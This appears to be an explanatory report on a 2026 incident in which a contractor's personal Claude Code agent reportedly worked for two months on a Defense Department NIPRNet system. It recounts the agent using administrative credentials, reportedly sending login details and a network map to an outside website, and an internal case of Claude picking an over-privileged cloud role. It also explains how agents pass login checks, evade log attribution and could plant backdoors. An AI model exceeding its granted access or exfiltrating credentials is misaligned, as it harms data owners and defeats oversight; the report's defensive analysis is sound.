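# The personal Claude Code agent reported on the Pentagon's NIPRNet in 2026

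## The network, the data and the coding agent

On 29 October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that an employee of Accenture, a consulting company with large US government contracts, had connected a sensitive Defense Department system to a personal Claude Code account. Claude Code is an AI coding agent made by Anthropic that writes code, runs commands, changes files and uses online services for its user. According to WIRED's anonymous sources, the agent ran on the Department's unclassified network, NIPRNet, for about two months and appears to have sent login details and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, and the Department does not comment on the status of its networks. Several outlets retold the story within days, including the technology site The Next Web, which said it had not independently verified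 WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*).

### NIPRNet and the classified networks

NIPRNet carries the Department's unclassified traffic, which includes most of its ordinary office work. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) provides the network to the rest of the Department. DISA's *SBU IP* (for "sensitive but unclassified"), a service description archived in 2016, lists e-mail, web services and file transfer among the network's uses. The customers it lists include the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military departments, the combatant commands and the Department's senior leadership. A DISA page from 2009, *NETWORK SERVICES (NS)*, spells out NIPRNet as the "Unclassified but Sensitive" Internet Protocol Router Network, where press accounts now write "Non-classified". The older name describes the contents better, because nothing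 on NIPRNet should be classified, but the Department would not want strangers to read much of it.

The network connects to the public internet through controlled gateways, which DISA calls Internet Access Points. DISA's description, now ten years old, also covers a Web Content Filter at the boundary, which checked the addresses that users requested and scanned the responses for malware. As described, the filter did not check the contents of outgoing requests. DISA may well have added other checks since then.

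A Department security rule, which STIG Viewer's *V-251333* (2024) reproduces, requires written approval from the office of the Department's chief information officer before anyone sets up a direct internet connection through a commercial provider outside the approved access points. The rule has a severity rating of "high". Its stated reason is that analysis of the Department's own incident reports had shown that the protection at NIPRNet's boundary was insufficient.

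Contractors can also use NIPRNet if a government agency sponsors them. An older FAQ on public.cyber.mil, a Department website for cybersecurity guidance, requires the connection into a contractor's premises to be a closed system, with no physical or logical link to the company's own network or internet line. This keeps the company's network separate from NIPRNet, but it does not by itself prevent an employee working inside the closed system from signing in to an outside service through the Department's gateways.

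Secret information belongs on a different network, SIPRNet, and top-secret information on another, JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System). 商傳媒's *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), a Taiwanese retelling of the WIRED story, explains that both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. Claude Code in its ordinary form could not work on either, because the program on the user's machine has to reach a model on remote servers.

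Nothing in the published accounts puts the agent, or an intruder, on SIPRNet or JWICS. However, developers test some tools and code on NIPRNet before deploying them on the isolated networks, according to *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a retelling of WIRED's report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, known in English as Phoenix. Experts whom WIRED interviewed thought someone with stolen credentials could plant a backdoor in the code while it was still on NIPRNet. If reviewers missed it, the backdoor would cross the air gap to the classified side with the rest of the software. 凤凰网 also makes clear that WIRED did not establish that this happened.

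### Controlled unclassified information

The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that agencies must protect and must review before any release. The label covers a very wide range of material. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) relays WIRED's examples: information about critical infrastructure, nuclear submarine propulsion, and vulnerabilities to chemical and biological terrorism. Two categories in the official CUI registry, kept by the US National Archives, closely match these examples: Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information and Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Another category, Controlled Technical Information, includes the engineering data with military or space uses that many defense contractors handle every day.

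These are examples of what CUI can include. Nobody has said publicly which categories were on this system, so there is no public basis for saying that submarine designs leaked.

CUI can also become more sensitive when it is combined. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who now teaches at the security consultancy IANS, gave WIRED an example that 凤凰网 repeats. The location of some dangerous material and the weak points of the building that stores it may each be unclassified. But an attacker who has both knows where to go and how to get in, so the combination may deserve classification. If Williams is right, a system that gathers material from several agencies is more sensitive than the label on any one document in it suggests.

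### What is known of the system

The public description of the system is short. Constantin and Bot Mutiny both say WIRED reported that several intelligence agencies use the system, that it contains CUI and that it runs on NIPRNet. Bot Mutiny adds that the system is centralised, and calls the part the employee reached a "coding environment", which normally means where developers write and test software. 商傳媒 calls it a production environment, which normally means where finished software runs for its users.

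The difference matters because a mistake in production is more likely to spread than one in a test area. The 商傳媒 article is not very careful, since it places an October 2026 event in the previous year, but the two descriptions need not conflict. All the accounts say the agent created cloud servers as well as writing code, and 凤凰网 and 商傳媒 say it also deployed software. That would fit a shared platform where developers for several agencies both build and run their software, but this is an inference, as no published account describes the system's layout.

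The retellings all draw on the same WIRED article, which relied on anonymous sources, so their agreement on most points is weaker evidence than it seems.

Much else is not public:

- the system's name;
- the agency or office that operates it, and the intelligence agencies that use it;
- the contract under which the employee worked there;
- the dates on which the two months began and ended.

The only date Bot Mutiny gives for the incident is "earlier this year", meaning 2026, which it attributes to WIRED's sources. Some of the rules that bear on the case changed during that year, so without a more precise date it is hard to say which version applied.

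### How a coding agent works

Claude Code consists of a program on the user's machine and an AI model that, in ordinary use, runs on servers Anthropic controls. The two work together by exchanging text. The model selects each step, such as opening a file or running a command, and the program carries it out because the model has no direct access to the machine.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to put the latest version of an application on a new test server.

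1. The program bundles this request with some standing instructions, a list of the actions available and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder. It sends the bundle to the model over the internet.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, for instance a command that lists the files in the project.
3. The program checks its settings. Depending on these, it either asks the user for permission or goes straight ahead.
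4. The program runs the command on the user's machine, with the rights that the user has there.
5. The program adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the model, which proposes the next action.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without proposing another action. Even a modest task can take dozens of rounds, as the agent opens the settings file, builds the application, hits an error, corrects a line, builds again, signs in to the cloud provider, starts the server and copies the files across. If the settings allow it, the agent can do all this while the user does something else. The model keeps no memory of its own between rounds, so the program resends the earlier conversation each time. A file that the agent opened in the second round may still be part of what the program sends in the fortieth.

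Data leaves the machine constantly in normal use. The model can only work with text that reaches it, so the program sends Anthropic's servers the contents of the files it opens for the model and the output of the commands it runs. If the program opens a settings file that contains a password, it sends the password too. Error messages and logs are less obviously sensitive, but they often contain user names, server names and internal addresses, and a coding agent reads many of them.

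The commands Claude Code runs can open their own network connections, separate from its connection to Anthropic. Installing a software library means contacting whoever hosts it. Saving code to a shared repository uploads it to the repository's server. Starting a cloud server means sending the provider an instruction and credentials that authorize it. Claude Code can also fetch web pages and, if the user sets this up, use tools run by other companies. Each call to one of those tools sends whatever text the model includes. The transfer that WIRED's sources describe, to a third-party website, would likewise have gone to somebody other than Anthropic.

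The published accounts concentrate on that website. But if the sources are right that an agent on a personal account worked on this system for two months, some material from the system must also have gone to Anthropic in that time, because that is how the product works. Nobody has said publicly what the material was or how much there was.

The personal account also matters because the individual accepts the terms and picks the settings, and the owner of the data has no say in either. An organisation that buys Claude Code for its staff can negotiate how long Anthropic keeps the data, set central limits on what the program may do, or access the model through a cloud provider it already uses.

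All the accounts leave out where the program was running. A work laptop, a virtual desktop or a server inside the coding environment would each fit the statement that the agent ran on the Department's network. Different security software would probably have been monitoring each of them.

### Credentials and administrative access

Credentials prove identity to a system. They include passwords, the cryptographic keys and certificates that software uses, and session tokens, which are strings of characters that a system issues after a successful login so that the user does not have to log in again at every click. A system that relies on credentials alone treats whoever presents valid ones as the account's owner, even if it is a thief or a program.

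Administrative access means the right to change a system itself, for example by starting servers or deploying software. In a coding environment, an administrator can change the systems that other people's work runs on, and often who else can use them, while an ordinary user might be able to edit only the files of one project.

Accounts of how the agent got administrative access differ slightly. Constantin, citing one of WIRED's sources, writes that the employee gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, and that this gave it administrative access. 商傳媒 reports that the employee's credentials already carried administrator rights, so the agent could write and deploy software, submit code and create cloud servers. 商傳媒's wording fits better with how coding agents work, because an agent has no rights of its own on a system and gets whatever access its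 login allows. In both accounts, the agent's access depended on what the Department or Accenture had allowed the employee's account to do. Neither has said why the account had administrative rights or whether the work required them.

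## The rules in force before the agent was connected

The security rules for a contractor's employee depend mainly on whose computers the work runs on. Accenture has to protect its own laptops and servers to a standard written for contractors when it keeps CUI on them. An Accenture employee who signs in to a Defense Department system must follow the Department's rules for that system, which bind everyone with an account there. WIRED's sources say the agent was on a Department system, so the Department's rules matter more here, although the contractor standard is better known.

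### Contractors' own computers

The Department holds contractors to Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the federal government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard's title limits it to "nonfederal systems and organizations". Contractors must meet the 110 requirements in Revision 2, from February 2020. NIST issued a third revision in May 2024, but the Department told contractors to stay with the second.

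Some of the requirements closely fit the reported conduct. A contractor must limit access to authorised users, authorised devices and processes acting for those users, such as a coding agent. It must also control connections to outside systems, give each account only the rights its work requires, and deny unapproved network traffic. To keep out unauthorised software, it must list either the programs it permits or the programs it bans. A list of permitted programs would prevent an employee from installing Claude Code on a company machine without approval and signing in with a personal account. If the contractor listed only banned programs, Claude Code might run until it was added to the list.

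NIST cannot enforce any of this. The standard binds a company through a clause in its defense contracts, "Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting", which gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A contractor that puts the protected information into an outside cloud service must choose one with security equivalent to the government's "moderate" baseline for cloud products. An individual's AI subscription is unlikely to meet that baseline.

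For years companies mostly assessed their own compliance, which the Department is trying to change with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The CMMC rule took effect on 16 December 2024, and the Department began including its requirements in contracts on 10 November 2025. Level 2, for contractors that hold CUI, tests the same 110 requirements. In the first phase most companies at this level could still assess themselves, with a senior official affirming the result every year. Phase 2 was scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, when a certificate from an independent assessor would become the normal condition for new contracts involving CUI.

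The incident came to light in October 2026, so it falls in the first phase of CMMC, whatever its exact dates. A contract signed before November 2025 might not mention CMMC. The scheme also excludes federal systems that contractors run for the government, so a certificate for Accenture would not cover the controls on the Department's coding environment. The certificate would be relevant only if the agent was running on an Accenture machine, which remains possible.

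### The Department's own systems

A government system needs a senior official's written approval before it goes live. Under the Department's instruction DoDI 8510.01 of July 2022, this official reviews the system's security controls and accepts the remaining risk. The controls are a subset of NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, whose fifth revision dates from September 2020. In September 2025 the Department announced a successor to this process, so the procedure may have differed for systems approved since then.

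The catalogue includes controls that allow only approved software to run, restrict the use of outside systems and block network traffic by default. Each system's owner selects and adjusts them. Nobody has published the selection for this system, so the public cannot tell whether the owner left out a control or chose one that did not work.

People also need approval, and the Department's standard access form, DD Form 2875, requires a justification and a supervisor's signature. Contractors must also give their company and contract number. The form distinguishes ordinary access from "privileged", or administrative, access. If the employee's account had administrative rights, somebody in the Department probably signed to approve them.

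Users normally also sign an agreement before they receive an account. The wording varies across the Department, but these agreements commonly forbid sharing passwords, installing software without approval or bypassing security controls. According to the sources, the employee gave the agent login credentials and let it bypass controls in the normal login process. Whether giving a password to a program counts as sharing it is debatable, but it seems unlikely that the employee had permission to connect a personal account from an outside company.

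The rule on unapproved internet connections, which is rated "high" severity, may not apply here. It covers separate lines to commercial providers, and no account suggests that the employee set one up. Claude Code could have reached the internet through NIPRNet's existing gateways.

### What the Department allowed AI to do

The Department allowed some generative AI tools on its unclassified network. The Air Force had run a chatbot called NIPRGPT there since June 2024, and in December 2025 the Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial models to its military, civilian and contractor staff.

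The Department had also approved Claude in certain forms. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's later lawsuit, sets out the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for cloud workloads at the Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover controlled unclassified information (CUI).

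Such an authorisation covers only the particular service that assessors have examined, not everything with the same brand name. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Department sends to its deployed models. But prompts sent from a personal account go to Anthropic's own servers. Using Claude with CUI would not have been new, but a personal account was the wrong way to do it.

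In early 2026 the Department's leadership was pushing for fewer limits on AI. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This was aimed at the restrictions that suppliers placed on the military. It did not relax the requirement for security approval before a tool was connected to a network, though a contractor under pressure to deliver may have paid more attention to the leadership's enthusiasm for AI than to that requirement.

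### How the Department excluded Claude

The "any lawful use" policy led directly to the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the Department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In talks that began in autumn 2025, the company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he warned, the Department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

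The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider boycott.

The formal designation followed on 3 March in two letters, which relied on different laws. The documents in these cases call the Defense Department the Department of War, a name the administration has used since September 2025.

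The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence activities or for commanding forces. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. Its definition of the risk uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and also covers extracting data.

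Both laws work through procurement, by controlling what the Department and its contractors may buy or use for certain work. Neither makes it an offence for a contractor's employee to open Claude Code. The regulations under § 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Jones Walker, reports that government lawyers similarly confirmed at a hearing in the California case that the designation did not apply to contractors who used Claude Code incidentally, under a general licence, to write software for a Department system.

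That concession comes close to this case but probably does not cover it. Writing code with an AI tool on a company computer and delivering the result is different from what the agent reportedly did, which was to sign in to the Department's system and create servers there. The system may also be a national security system, even though it runs on an unclassified network, because several intelligence agencies reportedly use it. The Department has not said how it categorizes the system.

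The broader instruction came from the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that a memorandum dated 6 March (5 March according to the California court) gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the Department's systems and networks. Companies had the same period to stop using the products on defense contracts. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

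Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify compliance by the deadline, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contractors face a stricter duty if the government issues a formal exclusion order under FASCSA. They must then report within three business days that they have used the excluded product on a contract, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The government had issued no such order against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* after the March letters.

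### The court cases

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the § 3252 designation and the two announcements of 27 February, effective 2 April. The Department could still drop Claude or change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

Davies signed a second removal memorandum, dated 2 April. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The new memorandum restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 to 29 September. The timing suggests that the Department wanted a removal order that would survive the injunction, though nobody there has explained the change.

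On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reported at the time that Anthropic's products therefore remained barred from Department work on covered systems. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

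Lin, of the Northern District of California, gave a final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The court held that the Department had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that arguing over contract terms did not make a supplier an adversary. It also noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

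A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute about its use in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The court found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in the Department's information systems as a national security risk, whether the Department or its contractors had put it there.

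The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, and the difference between "an adversary" and "any person" may explain part of the disagreement. Only the D.C. Circuit's reading leaves an exclusion in force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading also leaves contractors less certain of their position.

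On 13 October Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Department skipped the notice Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

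In this litigation, the Department objected to Anthropic's terms and to the company's influence over how Claude behaves. None of the litigation was about leaked data, and neither objection has much to do with which account an employee uses.

### Whether the ban applied at the time

凤凰网, citing WIRED, reports that Department staff were forbidden to use Claude as of October 2026. The incident happened at some point "earlier this year", and the rules changed several times.

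| When the agent was running | Position of Claude at the Department |
|---|---|
| January to 26 February 2026 | No ban; approved versions in official use |
| 27 February to 5 March | Ban announced, with a six-month phase-out; formal designation from 3 March |
| 6 March to 1 April | First removal order running; both designations in force, because the injunction of 26 March took effect only on 2 April |
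| 2 April to 29 September | Second removal order running; only the § 4713 designation in force |
| After 29 September | Removal deadline past |

It is therefore impossible to say whether any ban existed when the employee connected the agent. WIRED published its report on 29 October, and its sources say the agent had been running for about two months when somebody found it. So the employee must have connected it by about the end of August, at least four weeks before the final removal deadline.

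If the connection came after early March, the employee was using a product that the Department had ordered removed but was still phasing out. The removal was still unfinished in September, when Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described the coming move of the Department's classified work to other suppliers. A transition period for approved systems would hardly have protected a new, unapproved connection from a personal account, but it is unclear from the published descriptions of the two memoranda whether they banned new uses immediately.

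News of the order also spread slowly. The defense contractor General Atomics told its suppliers in April, in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July. Neither Accenture nor the Department has said whether or when staff on this contract heard of the ban.

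### Whether the rules failed

A missing rule is the least convincing explanation for the case. The requirements on unapproved software, outside services and shared credentials all predate 2026, and they apply to Claude Code as much as to any other program. A rule that named coding agents might have settled some unclear points, such as what an employee may let an agent do with a login, but the case probably did not depend on them.

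Many of the rules, including user agreements, relied on people obeying them. The removal of Claude depended on contractors searching their own systems and reporting what they found, in the Air Force laboratory's case through an online form. Breaking Defense notes that this is difficult even for an honest company, because software from other suppliers may use Anthropic's products without disclosing it. An employee's private subscription would be even harder to find, because the company neither bought it nor received the bills.

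Anthropic's terms have the same weakness. The company responded to WIRED by citing its usage policy, which, according to 凤凰网, forbids users from bypassing authentication, device protection or monitoring without authorisation. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect some harmful activity and can intervene. But an agent writing software with a valid login looks much like any other customer's agent, and Anthropic may have been unable to tell that this customer lacked permission.

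The Department has published nothing about the technical checks on this system, so they are harder to judge. According to the court record in California, the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop all its users from reaching Anthropic's tools. The government's personnel office announced that it had blocked access with immediate effect. A similar block at NIPRNet's gateways would probably have cut Claude Code off from its model. If the sources are right about the two months, either NIPRNet had no such block on the agent's route or the block did not work.

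Before 27 February the Department had no particular reason to single out Anthropic's servers. A system that blocked connections to every unapproved destination would still have stopped the agent, as well as personal agents from OpenAI or Google, which the ban on Claude did not cover.

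## How an agent with a person's login passes access controls

A block on outside connections works no matter who is using the agent. The Department also relies on controls over who can log in to a system and what they can do there. According to WIRED, the agent got past these controls by using the employee's login.

Bot Mutiny gives the fullest retelling. The employee wanted to automate coding and starting cloud servers. The employee's login gave the agent administrative rights and let it bypass the usual login checks, and the agent also saved code into the system on the employee's behalf. 凤凰网 and Constantin repeat these points, but Bot Mutiny and Constantin attribute the part about the credentials to a single unnamed source.

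### Which credentials the employee handed over

"Bypass" makes it sound as though the agent broke into something, but none of the accounts describes a break-in. They also don't say what the "login credentials" were. There are at least three possibilities, and each would point to a different failure:

- **A password.** If a password alone opened an account with administrative access, the system either didn't require a second factor or had exempted this account.
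- **A key for programs.** Cloud providers issue long strings of characters that let software start servers without a person logging in each time. The key would have worked as designed, and the failure would be that an employee could pass it to an unapproved program.
- **An open session.** The employee may have logged in normally and let the agent work inside the session, so that the agent never faced the login at all.

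The word "bypass" fits an agent that uses a key or an open session better than one that uses a password, because a key or session lets the agent skip the steps a person goes through.

If the agent did send login credentials to an outside website, those credentials were text that a program can copy, unlike the secret key on a smart card. This doesn't settle the question, because the agent may have found other passwords in the files it read.

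### What the login controls verify

The Department's usual login uses the Common Access Card, a smart card it gives its staff and many contractors. The card's chip holds a private key that never leaves the chip. At login, the system sends the card a random number, the cardholder types a PIN, and the chip signs the number with its key. The system then checks the signature against a certificate in the cardholder's name. The card and the PIN count as two factors because a thief would need both.

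A successful login is strong evidence that the card was in the reader and that somebody there knew the PIN, but it isn't evidence of who gives the commands afterwards. The system then accepts each request that carries the session token, and a program working inside the session sends the same token as the employee.

Other second factors have the same limit. Some security keys need a touch, which a program can't supply, so they show that a person was present at that moment. A system can require another touch before a risky step, such as giving an account new rights. A person must then be present for that step, although people sometimes touch keys without reading what they are approving.

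Administrators should also have two accounts, an ordinary one for e-mail and documents and a privileged one for changing systems. The separation limits the damage if, for example, an administrator opens a malicious e-mail attachment. It would also have limited the agent if the employee had given it only the ordinary account. But according to the sources, the agent had administrative access, and a system can't tell an agent from an employee when both present valid credentials for the same privileged account.

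Short sessions limit how long a stolen or forgotten login stays useful. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, limit sessions at the highest assurance level to 12 hours and recommend ending them after 15 minutes without activity. The 15-minute limit works because people stop typing when they leave their desks, but an agent can keep a session active while its user is away.

If the system enforced the 12-hour limit, somebody had to log in again every working day, roughly forty times in two months. Either the employee kept logging in and the agent resumed each time, or the agent had a credential that did not expire with the session. Nobody has said publicly which limits the system used.

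Before granting access, a system can check the device by requiring a certificate that only the organisation's computers hold and a report that the machine has current security updates. An agent on the employee's approved work laptop would pass, while the same agent on a home computer should fail. Some device checks also list the installed software. These come closest to detecting an agent, but they would show only that Claude Code was on the machine, not which commands came from it.

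### Least privilege

Least privilege means that an account has only the rights its work requires. The limits apply whether a person or a program uses the account. If the employee's account had been limited to creating small servers in a test area, the agent would have been too, whatever credentials it held and however it got them.

However, an account that is reasonable for a person may still be too powerful for an agent. An employee needs enough rights for everything they might do over several months, including occasional emergencies. An agent setting up one test server needs only a tiny part of those rights. The employee also uses most of them rarely and with some thought, while an agent whose first attempt fails can try one after another within minutes.

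*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside Anthropic in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control instead. An automated check blocked the action. Even if the check had missed it, the action would have failed from an account that lacked permission to assign that role.

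Some organisations therefore grant administrative rights only on request, for a stated reason and for about an hour. Under this arrangement, the employee would have had to ask again for each piece of work. That is tedious for a developer who starts servers all day, which is one reason permanent administrative rights persist.

### The log entry for a new server

In this invented example, an employee called J. Doe logs in at 08:55 and creates a server at 10:14 by typing a command. At 10:31, Doe's coding agent creates another server from the same machine, in the same session. The cloud provider might record the two requests as follows.

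| Field | Doe's request | The agent's request | What the field records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:32 | 10:31:07 | When the request arrived |
| Account | j.doe-admin | j.doe-admin | Whose credentials came with it |
| Second factor | Yes, at 08:55 | Yes, at 08:55 | How the session began |
| Session | 7f3a | 7f3a | Which login it belongs to |
| Source address | 10.20.4.17 | 10.20.4.17 | Which machine sent it |
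| Program | Command-line tool | Command-line tool | Which software sent it |
| Action | Create server | Create server | What the account requested |
| Server name | test-14 | test-15 | The name in the request |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed | Whether the account had the right |

Only the time and the server's name differ. The agent runs the same command-line tool as Doe, so the provider receives the same kind of request. Every entry is accurate, but the second-factor entry is misleading in the agent's case. It refers to something Doe did 96 minutes earlier, and a reader could easily think Doe approved the new server.

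The entries would differ more if Doe normally created servers through the provider's website. The program field would then show a browser for Doe and a command-line tool for the agent. This would be only a hint, because developers also write ordinary scripts that start servers. The source address might also change if the agent ran on another machine. A long run of entries, such as forty servers started between midnight and 3 a.m., would be a better clue than any single entry.

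No field records who decided to create the server. Claude Code can export a record of its sessions and the tools it uses, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*, and this would supply part of the missing information. But the organisation has to set up the export, and it can hardly do so for a program it doesn't know about.

### Code saved under the employee's name

Code raises the same problem and stays in use longer. Developers usually save code with Git, a program that records each change with an author's name and e-mail address taken from the settings on the developer's machine. Claude Code runs the copy of Git already installed on that machine, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, so the changes it saves carry the developer's name.

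By default, Claude Code adds a line at the end of the description of each change, naming the Claude model as co-author. The line is useful, but it is only text, and a user can turn it off. An organisation can't enforce it, because Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists this opt-out among the few choices that take effect at any level of the settings. The line also doesn't show how much of the code the model wrote, or whether the developer read it. No one has published whether the changes in this case carried the line.

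A digital signature on the change wouldn't help much. It proves that somebody used the developer's signing key, and an agent on the developer's machine may be able to use that key too.

A reviewer who sees a trusted colleague's name on code may look less closely and assume that the colleague can explain every line. Jake Williams, the former NSA hacker whom WIRED interviewed, warned that automated code scanners look for accidental weaknesses and may miss a deliberate backdoor or a mistake in the program's logic. He added that AI puts more pressure on reviewers because it writes code much faster than people do, according to 凤凰网. Reviewers have to catch what the scanners miss, and they do so less effectively when they don't know who or what wrote the code.

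If the employee's credentials leaked, changes under the employee's name could have come from the employee, the agent or an intruder. Investigators would have to check every change made under that name while the credentials worked.

### What the user can restrict in Claude Code

Anthropic offers some controls to users and others to their organisations. It changed several of them during 2026, so they may have worked differently when the employee connected the agent.

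The most visible control is the permission prompt. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Another mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends using it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

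New sessions on personal plans have started in auto mode since 14 August 2026. The employee must have connected the agent by about the end of August, so it probably started in Manual mode unless the employee chose another mode.

Manual mode may not have made much difference. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. It also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

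Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no real project at stake. Staff on a Defense Department system might be more careful, but they would very likely tire of the prompts too, and an agent that works for two months produces a lot of them.

Permission prompts protect a user from unexpected actions by the agent. Because the user answers them, they can't protect a system's owner when that user has decided to let the agent in. Anthropic says in its security documentation that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it" and that the user is responsible for reviewing what it proposes.

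Claude Code also has a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out secret keys, and without the file limit it could escape the sandbox and regain access to the network. Users can also list files and settings that contain credentials, so that commands in the sandbox can't read them.

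Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it covers only the commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages work outside it, as do any added tools from other companies that run on the user's machine. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. Even a well-configured sandbox wouldn't have prevented the agent from using its administrative access, because the agent's job included starting cloud servers, which the sandbox would have had to allow.

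### What an organisation can restrict

Organisations can use managed settings, which override anything a user sets, to require the sandbox, forbid particular commands and disable the mode that skips the checks. Whether these settings affect a personal account depends on how they reach the program.

Some organisations deliver the settings from Anthropic's servers when an employee signs in with a work account. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* states that accounts outside the organisation don't receive them, so they don't apply to a personal account. The same page describes the settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary".

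The alternative is to put the settings on the machine, where they apply to anyone who uses Claude Code, whichever account they sign in with. One setting lists the organisations whose accounts may sign in. According to a copy of the settings list kept by the GitHub user brewpirate, the login fails for any other account. This would have stopped the employee at login.

Anthropic notes that a user with administrator rights on the machine can change the settings, and that they apply only to Claude Code. If the agent ran on a server that the employee administered, the employee might have had those rights. An organisation also has to think of installing the settings on machines where nobody is supposed to be using Claude Code. A list of permitted programs would be simpler and would also cover other companies' agents.

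Organisations can also block personal accounts on the network through tenant restrictions. Staff internet traffic passes through a server called a web proxy, which adds a list of approved organisations to every request for Claude. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other account. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes the purpose as preventing personal use on company networks. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list. Many organisations already decrypt traffic for security, though running such a system takes work. The feature is available to Enterprise customers and to organisations that pay for direct access to Anthropic's models.

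Anthropic has a similar feature for Claude for Government, its service for public agencies, but it controls only which agency's account a person can use on that service. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a contractor who supports several agencies and has accounts with more than one of them. A personal account connects to the ordinary service, so the Department would have needed the commercial version of the feature or a plain block on Anthropic's addresses. Neither version of the feature affects traffic that doesn't go through the proxy.

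The controls that a personal account can't easily bypass are those on the machine and the network, and they belong to the Department or Accenture. Neither has said whether it had any of these controls in place.

### Separate identities for agents

NIST and several governments' security agencies have proposed that each agent have its own account, with a named person responsible for it, instead of using a person's login. The account would have only the permissions needed for the current task, and its credentials would expire soon afterwards.

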